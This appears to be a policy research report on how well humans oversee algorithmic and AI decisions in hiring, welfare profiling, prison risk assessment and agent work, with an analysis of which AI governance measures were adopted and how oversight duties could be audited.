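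Green shows convincingly that policymakers assumed oversight would work. His evidence that it can't work is more mixed. Many of the experiments he cites used laypeople, and a judge who detains more people than a tool recommends may be weighing things the tool leaves out (though this would hardly excuse the racial disparity). Green also mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many wrong risk scores.

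### Experiments on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had added well or repaid a lot.

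About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Even when either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Without AI they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI gave it.

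Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the problem was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The participants were still deciding, but they didn't decide well by the experiment's measures. The result would be a partial success under a rule meant to preserve human influence, but a failure under one meant to prevent discrimination, which is closer to the AI Act's stated purpose. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

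The stakes were small, since a "hired" applicant earned about €4, and no manager was watching the participants. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

A University of Washington experiment found more deference. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices tended to follow the AI's bias. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so they do not establish a general rate at which people defer to software.

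### Overseeing AI agents

An overseer of an AI agent has to check a series of actions instead of a single score. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, failed visibly or contained a silent defect, a fault that isn't obvious from the result. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An auditor therefore learns little from asking overseers whether they feel in control, or from confirming that they opened the file.

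Better displays may not make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies of how people check the record of an agent's steps. With the existing display, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

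*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that testing every possible sequence of actions is too expensive for most deployers. It therefore proposes building supervision into the agent's work as it happens. Breeden, however, doubts that a human can realistically be in the loop for everything agents do. If both are right, some uses of agents cannot have effective case-by-case oversight.

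These are mostly small studies of programming and similar tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled research on oversight relies mainly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

### Poland's job centres

Older government systems provide some field evidence. In 2014 Poland gave its nearly 350 job centres software that used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, covered around 30% of the unemployed people profiled and in practice entitled them to little help. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics indicated that they overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

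Here, clerks followed the profiling 99% of the time, probably out of deference. They lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so a good opinion of it evidently does not explain why staff followed it.

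Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while elsewhere it was one part of a wider assessment, so the national average would not describe either group well. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same software, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped oversight. Warning the clerks about automation bias would not have given them more time or more tolerant supervisors.

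### Why the override rate is not enough

In the two invented offices below, staff override 1% of results.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 8 |
| Correct results reversed | 2 | 2 |
| Errors left | 4 | 94 |

Office A has good software and an attentive overseer, while Office B has poor software and an overseer who misses 92% of the errors. An auditor needs the software's error rate to tell the offices apart. Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the largest share of errors that staff could be correcting, which is 10% in Office B.

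It would also help to know how the override rate changes when the software changes. If a faulty update doubles the errors and the override rate stays the same, staff are probably not checking much. The Allegheny County case is encouraging because staff rejected many of the scores that a technical fault had distorted.

### Catalonia's prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, break the terms of a release or become violent. The results inform decisions on parole and temporary leave. Staff rarely change the tool's rating, according to Jordi Camps, a Catalan prison official. Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reported him saying that they did so in only 1% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quoted him as saying that the final rating matched the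 software's in "95% of cases, if not more".

Staff may have good reason to leave most ratings unchanged. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool independently, found that people given the same 43 items of information predicted about as well as the software. Castillo also reports that the tool tends to be more lenient than human experts. Inmates might therefore be worse off if staff relied on it less.

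But neither the tool nor the experts are very accurate, so if they worked independently, they would probably disagree more than one time in twenty. The high agreement suggests that staff rarely form a separate opinion after seeing the result. However, staff enter many of the risk factors themselves, so their judgement may influence the rating earlier. A psychologist who expects an unfair result could also adjust an input, and the override rate wouldn't show it.

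An audit for the Catalan authorities makes it possible to estimate how much the overrides could achieve. According to Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), about 7% of the released inmates in its data reoffended violently. The full version of the tool had rated 28% of these as high-risk, along with 10% of the others. For 1,000 inmates, that means it failed to rate about 49 violent reoffenders as high-risk and gave a high rating to about 93 people who did not reoffend violently. If staff changed ten ratings, they could correct at most 7% of these 142 cases. (Not all of them are really mistakes, since a "medium" rating counts as a miss here, and a person can be high-risk and still not reoffend.)

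Nobody could routinely check whether the changed ratings were better, because the prison system did not systematically record who reoffended. The auditors recommended collecting this data and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

More overrides might not have helped. US probation officers can also depart from a risk tool's rating, and *Risk Assessment Overrides* describes the effect in its subtitle as "shuffling the risk deck without any improvements in prediction". Martínez Cristóbal argues from Spanish documents and technical evaluations that institutional caution and automation bias make the AI Act's supervision requirement ineffective in practice. The Act's duties for such systems do not apply yet, so it is too early to conclude that, but it's a reasonable prediction if nothing else changes.

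### Ways to improve oversight

Training is the usual remedy proposed for automation bias. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends it, together with explainable decisions, a clear interface and operators with suitable expertise and intentions. According to research that Green cites, training reduces automation bias somewhat but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal unconscious bias.

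Deliberate friction has better support. According to experiments that Green cites, people can work with software more effectively if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see its suggestion. Colombia's Constitutional Court applied a similar test to the judge who consulted ChatGPT. But making a preliminary decision takes nearly as long as deciding without software, so an employer that automated to save time has little reason to require it. From a structural point of view, the extra time is partly a benefit, because staff stay in practice.

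Some agencies add friction to overrides by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each one. This might prevent careless reversals like Petra's, but it also makes agreeing with the software the easiest option, and Poland's clerks already had reasons to avoid disagreement. Green lists this measure among those that still need evaluation.

An organisation could instead plant errors among the real cases and see how many its overseers catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. *Looks Fine to Me* used the same principle to measure oversight in a laboratory. There is much less evidence that planted errors make caseworkers or recruiters more careful over time. The planted errors must also be as subtle as real ones, and someone must remove them before they affect a real applicant.

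Whether adding a second reviewer helps depends on how the two decisions are combined. Suppose two people like Jonas independently check the 1,000 applications. If either can reverse a result, they catch 64 errors but create about 88 new ones, leaving 124. If both have to agree, they catch only 16 but create about two, leaving 86. Two reviewers who must agree therefore do better than the software alone, even though one reviewer like Jonas does worse. In practice they won't be fully independent, because they see the same output and perhaps each other's opinion. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, one of Green's main sources on automation bias, found that the bias affects teams as well as individuals.

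Green's own proposal is to oversee the whole system. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use it, to show that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

The Catalan audit shows that this kind of oversight can find problems that a person reviewing one inmate at a time could not have discovered. The short version of RisCanvi had not given a high-risk rating to any of the inmates who later broke the terms of their release. Fewer than 1% of assessments preceded such a breach, so an individual psychologist would hardly have noticed. The auditors also found that the cut-off score for this risk was 0.97 in the software but 3.20 in the documentation.

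In Poland, too, institutions rather than clerks ended the profiling. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019. This took about five years, and the court's objection had little to do with whether the profiles were correct. Whole-system oversight also allows software to make every individual decision, so it preserves human influence over the policy but not over each case.

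### What an audit should ask for

An audit of an oversight duty should ask the organisation for evidence on at least the following:

- **The software's error rate**, from a random sample of all decisions. People who cannot see the software's answer should decide these cases again, since complaints alone would miss the errors nobody noticed.
- **How many errors overseers catch and how many correct results they reverse**, using planted or already known errors. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 40% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way.
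- **Whether they can act**, judged by the time they have per case, the steps an override requires and what happened to staff who made one. Auditors should ask the staff confidentially as well as their managers.
- **Overrides by office, by overseer and by group of people affected**, with any changes to the inputs that staff made after seeing a result.
- **Final outcomes** for the software alone, for people alone and for the two together.
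- **What the organisation changed** after earlier errors, and who has the power to suspend the system.

The comparison of outcomes is the most important item and the one organisations are least likely to have. It requires them to record what happened later, which Catalonia did not do, and to have some people decide without seeing the software's advice. For decisions such as parole, nobody observes what an inmate would have done if released earlier, so the auditor may have to rely partly on expert judgement.

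Someone also has to decide in advance what to do if an audit fails. If the overseer is there to reduce errors and doesn't, the organisation should improve the arrangement, stop using the software or, for some routine decisions, remove the overseer. If the law requires a human because people should make this kind of decision, the organisation has to keep the overseer and give her enough time and independence to decide, even if the software alone would make fewer mistakes.

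## Which features separated adopted measures from stalled ones

An audit can test an oversight duty only after someone has adopted it, and several of the proposals in the earlier sections have not been adopted. Seven features might explain which proposals were: an identifiable claimant, a body that already has the mandate, a named duty-holder with an observable act, an existing text to amend, low cost, a triggering scandal, and an agreed unit of measurement. Nobody has shown that any of the adopted measures reduces structural risk, so these cases can help explain adoption but not effectiveness.

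### Two theories of how proposals become policy

The best-known theory of policy change is the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies it to the Gulf states. In this framework, policy changes when three streams converge. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, public opinion and lobbying. The streams mostly move independently, so a good proposal may have to wait for a "policy window" in which all three line up.

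The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus mainly to make it easier to comply with the AI Act, and legislators used the opportunity to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. In the Gulf states, top-down national plans shape how problems are defined and how solutions are chosen and adopted, and competing interest groups matter less. Canada's Treasury Board had similar control over federal departments, because it could define the problem, choose a solution and adopt it without waiting for Parliament.

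The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) that a bad situation becomes a political issue once someone gives a convincing account of who or what caused it. She distinguished four types of cause. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives floods as an example of an accidental cause and companies that chose profits over pollution control as an example of an intentional one. A cause is mechanical when machines or obedient people carry out somebody else's plan, and inadvertent when people act deliberately but do harm they did not intend.

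Structural AI risk is at most an unintended result of deliberate choices. For example, a bank that automates lending wants to save money, not to reduce its applicants' influence. Stone thought explanations based on complex systems were politically weak because they offer nobody to blame and no obvious place to intervene.

Governor Newsom's veto of California's first workplace bill, SB 7, fits her theory well. He objected in his veto message that the bill "fails to directly address incidents of misuse" (California Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025). A legislator who insists that bills address misuse will find it hard to support a rule against structural harm.

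### Tests for the seven features

Each feature needs a test that two readers could apply to the same text and get the same answer:

- **Claimant:** someone affected can start a complaint, appeal or lawsuit under the measure because of what happened to them.
- **Mandate:** an existing body could adopt the measure without new legislation or a new treaty.
- **Observable act:** the measure names who must act, and a document or simple test would show whether they did.
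- **Existing text:** a law, treaty or regular survey on the subject was already in force, and drafters could amend, replace or extend it.
- **Low cost:** a typical party bound by the measure could comply by writing something down or carrying on as before.
- **Scandal:** the sponsors or adopters cited recent, publicised harm to identifiable people.
- **Unit:** two people with the same records would get the same number for the thing the measure protects or limits.

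In Kingdon's terms, a scandal belongs to the problem stream. An observable act, an existing text and a unit make a solution ready to use, while a mandate and low cost make the politics easier. In Stone's terms, a claimant or a scandal provides a victim, and a named duty-holder is someone to hold responsible.

### The scored cases

The table covers the ten instruments listed at the start of the report, plus four measures for comparison. "Part" means a measure meets only half the test, or only some versions of it do. Stages are as of December 2026.

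| Measure | Stage | Claimant | Mandate | Act | Text | Low cost | Scandal | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enforced | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No | No | No |
| Canada's directive | In application | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| Algorithm registers | In application | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Part |
| Monitoring of AI suppliers in finance | In application | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
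| Rulings reserved for judges (China, Colombia) | In application | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Part | Part |
| EU bans on AI intimate imagery and child abuse material | In application | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |
| AI Act, human oversight | Adopted | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 947 | Adopted | Part | No | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| California's SB 7 | Proposed (vetoed) | Part | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
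| US Algorithmic Accountability Act | Proposed | No | No | Yes | No | No | Part | No |
| Monitoring of AI herding | Proposed | No | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No | No |
| US ban on automated nuclear launch | Proposed | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Proposed | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human-influence index | Proposed | No | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No | No |

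SB 947 is only at the adopted stage because its duties start on 1 July 2027.

Some of these scores are debatable. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to an authority, but the authority does not have to settle the complainant's own case. Californian workers can go to the Labor Commissioner, but neither bill lets them sue. Under "act", four measures get "Part" because outsiders can check only some of what the rule requires. A signature, for example, shows that a judge issued a ruling but not that she reached it herself. The three measures with "Part" under "unit" involve systems, rulings and images, which people can roughly count, although they may disagree about borderline cases.

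The index is marked "No" for its unit because researchers haven't agreed on what to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for instance, leaves open how its 0-to-1 number for human agency would reflect the distribution of influence among people, so a country where a hundred people controlled everything might score high or low.

If "Part" counts as half, the eight adopted measures have 3.3 features on average and the other six have 2.1. But the number of features predicts individual cases poorly. The AI Act's oversight duty became law with one of the seven features, while the nuclear ban has three and a half and is not law.

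A combination of two features better separates the adopted measures from the stalled ones: an existing body with the mandate to act, and an act that is at least partly observable. Of the six measures for which an existing body had the mandate, the four that also had such an act are now in application, while the two that lacked one, herding and the index, are still proposals. Half of the measures that needed new legislation or a treaty were adopted. Low cost hardly separates the groups, since three of the eight adopted measures have it and so do three of the other six.

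The mandate test makes part of this result unsurprising, because a body that needs nobody's permission can act more easily. The result is also fragile, because rating herding "Part" would break the pattern. Someone could choose that rating because one of the FSB's proposed herding indicators is a count of the firms that use each AI model, and supervisors could easily observe whether a firm had reported which models it uses.

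### Matched comparisons

Comparing measures that are similar in most ways gives better evidence than comparing all the measures in the table, because fewer differences could explain why one was adopted and another stalled.

Canada's directive and the Algorithmic Accountability Act both require impact assessments and name who must complete them, so requiring an observable act wasn't enough to get the American bill passed. The directive had two other advantages. The Treasury Board could issue it without legislation, and it applied to government departments, which are an easier and cheaper target than companies. Comparing the two measures can't separate the effects of these advantages. Two other Canadian measures suggest that the target matters in its own right. Both needed a legislature's approval, but Ontario's law on public bodies passed, while AIDA, which covered companies, failed.

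The two California bills are the most closely matched pair. They had the same governor, subject and lead author, Senator Jerry McNerney, and in the table they differ only in cost. Who could bring a claim doesn't explain the different outcomes, because earlier amendments to SB 7 had removed the right to sue and the right to appeal, according to CSDA (2025), an association of local public agencies. Support in the legislature doesn't explain them either. SB 7 passed the Senate 28–9 and the Assembly 45–17, as Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reported. Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, so SB 7 had enough support in the Senate and was nine votes short in the Assembly.

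"Cost" in this pair therefore means cost as one governor judged it. After the veto, McNerney promised a version "without undue burdens on businesses", as Elletson reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). He introduced SB 947 in February 2026 to address the governor's objections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. But the final bill no longer included advance notices, coverage of contractors or the limit on customer ratings, so we can't tell from this pair which change was decisive. Newsom might also have been willing to sign a broader bill in 2026 than in 2025.

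An existing mandate can count against a bill. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he argued that forthcoming privacy rules partly covered its subject. In the same batch of vetoes, he rejected a bill on reports about power cuts because it duplicated work by the state's utilities regulator.

In finance, the same supervisors have a mandate to monitor both suppliers and herding, often at the same firms, and nobody can bring a claim about either. Only supplier monitoring has progressed far, so a mandate isn't sufficient. Supplier monitoring has an observable act, an existing text and a unit, but because it has all three, this comparison can't show which of them mattered. Another difference is that supplier outages have happened, while AI herding has not caused a crash.

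In the AI Omnibus, the same legislators postponed the oversight duty and added the new bans on the same day, although neither had harmonised standards. In the preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they justified the bans by citing violence against women and children and an "urgent need" for a prohibition. Both measures required legislation and offer similar ways to complain, so neither the mandate nor the claimant explains the difference. Every other feature favours the bans at least somewhat. The bans also addressed harm attributed to deliberate acts and faced little organised opposition, so the comparison is weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

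The claimant is the same within each of the four pairs. The impression that individual rights survive when broader duties fail comes from less closely matched cases, such as Colorado's law and Canada's Bill C-36.

### How long adoption takes

The table of features treats the human-influence index as stalled alongside the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but the index is much younger. These are the times from first proposal to binding text for the adopted measures with reasonably clear dates:

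| Measure | First proposal | Binding text | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | January 2012 | April 2016 | 4.3 |
| AI Act, human oversight | April 2021 | July 2024 | 3.2 |
| UK algorithm register | November 2021 | February 2024 | 2.3 |
| California's workplace law, counted from SB 7 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 1.8 |
| Canada's directive, counted from the start of drafting | October 2017 | April 2019 | 1.5 |
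| EU bans on AI intimate imagery and child abuse material | After November 2025 | July 2026 | Under 0.7 |

The median time from proposal to adoption was about two years. Kulveit and colleagues suggested their metrics of human influence in January 2025, so the idea was 1.9 years old by December 2026. Three of the six adopted measures took longer than that to be adopted. RAND's version of the metrics, from April 2026, was about eight months old in December.

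The delay so far is only weak evidence that the index will fail. If 50 of 100 similar proposals eventually succeed, and half of those successes take more than 1.9 years, governments will have adopted 25 by now, and 25 of the remaining 75 will still succeed. The chance of success for a proposal that is still waiting has therefore fallen from one in two to one in three. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the observation ends before the outcome is known.

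The delay is more informative for older proposals. In December 2026, the Algorithmic Accountability Act was 7.7 years old, the proposal for herding monitoring was about nine, and the call for a weapons treaty was about fourteen. All three had waited longer than the slowest adopted measure in the table. The proposed nuclear ban was 3.7 years old, and only the GDPR had taken longer than that to be adopted, but the clause in the Senate's draft defence act means the idea is still active.

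The true median is probably more than two years, because some slower proposals have yet to be adopted and so are missing from the table. Counting from earlier precursors would also change the results a lot. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR would have taken 26 years if counted from the Commission's 1990 draft directive.

### Problems with the sample

With seven features and three possible scores for each, a row can be filled in 2,187 ways, but the table has only 14 rows, so many explanations would fit. The rows also aren't independent, since SB 947 is a revision of SB 7 and the same supervisors handle both financial cases.

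The sample also heavily overrepresents successes. Governments adopted eight of the 14 measures, or 57%. US states enacted only 14 of the 191 AI bills introduced in 2023, about 7%, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 bills on labelling AI content and similar kinds of transparency, and found that seven, or 16%, became law. None of the ten US federal bills did. Most of the unsuccessful bills expired when a legislative session ended, so the Algorithmic Accountability Act's failure was ordinary and may need no special explanation.

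A fair sample would include hundreds of forgotten bills, many of which surely named a duty-holder and required an observable act. Having both features may be close to necessary for adoption, but it must be far from sufficient.

Hindsight is another problem, since anyone who knows that the supplier programme succeeded will more readily see its reporting duty as clear. A better study would give the texts to two readers who didn't know the outcomes and publish how often their scores differed. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness, because people usually recognise a policy window after a proposal has been adopted.

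### Whether the features remove the structural content

A measure passes a simple test of structural content if people would make more of the decisions when everyone complied with it perfectly. Four of the eight adopted measures pass at least partly: the rules for judges, Canada's directive at its two higher levels, Article 22 if read strictly, and SB 947 for employers that used to rely on software alone. Three of the six others also pass: the nuclear ban, the weapons treaty and SB 7. By this rough count, adopted measures are no less structural than the rest.

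The loss is clearer in the history of individual measures. France's ban on basing certain decisions only on a profile became a European right with exceptions. The EU expert group's idea that people should decide whether to use a system at all became a list of product features. Several of the features that separated adopted measures from stalled ones encourage such changes. A claimant must have been harmed personally, so drafters describe the harm as something that happens to one person. An observable act has to leave evidence, and an overseer's independent judgement usually leaves none, unlike her name on a form.

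Scandals favour action on harms that people can see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes governments that keep providing emergency relief to visibly collapsing sectors while people's role in the economy erodes unnoticed. The table contains only one hint of this pattern. The bans are the only measure with a "Yes" for scandal, and they would leave human decision-making almost unchanged.

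A rule can be structural and still easy to comply with if it forbids something that hardly anyone does yet, as the rules for judges and the nuclear ban do. Such a rule makes few organizations return decisions to people, because most can comply by carrying on as before. California adopted another rule of this sort in 2026. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Like the rules for judges, it protects an established profession.

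A designer who wants to keep a decision in human hands should therefore try to act before organisations automate it. Requiring banks to keep their loan officers is much cheaper than requiring them to hire new ones. But early support may not last. Once good software exists, the same rule becomes expensive, and companies that accepted it will have a reason to seek its repeal.

### Scoring an untried proposal

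The scoring would be more convincing if it predicted something. Kulveit and colleagues listed "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" among their economic metrics, and no regulator seems to collect it. Suppose the Bank of England and the FCA added a question to their AI survey asking firms how much money their AI systems committed last year without a person approving each transaction.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
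|---|---|---|
| Claimant | No | The figure concerns a firm's total spending |
| Mandate | Yes | The regulators already run the survey |
| Observable act | Yes | A firm either gives a figure or doesn't |
| Existing text | Yes | The survey already asks about the authority of AI agents |
| Low cost | Part | Some firms would have to record who approved what |
| Scandal | No | No well-known case yet |
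| Unit | Part | Money is easy to count, but "unsupervised" needs a definition |

The total is four, compared with two and a half for the general index. The proposal also combines a mandate with an observable act, like all four measures that existing bodies put into practice. If the pattern is real, the regulators could adopt the proposal within a survey cycle or two. Their interest in agents' autonomy helps, but enforcement is unlikely because the survey is voluntary.

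The definition of supervised spending would need the most work. Suppose an agent pays 40,000 invoices of £250 each, and a clerk approves them in batches of 500. She clicks 80 times and probably reads very few invoices. The firm's unsupervised spending is nothing if batch approval counts as supervision, and £10 million if it doesn't. The regulators could count a payment as supervised only if someone saw it individually and could have stopped it. The firm would then report £10 million, and two accountants would probably agree on the figure.

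California's SB 951 kept its cost down by adding to a layoff notice employers already had to send. A financial firm could likewise take most of its answer from existing payment records.

Asking the question would not return any decisions to people, and the answers would leave out many that matter. When software refuses a loan, no money moves, so a bank that automated all its refusals could truthfully answer zero. The regulators would have to ask about refusals separately.
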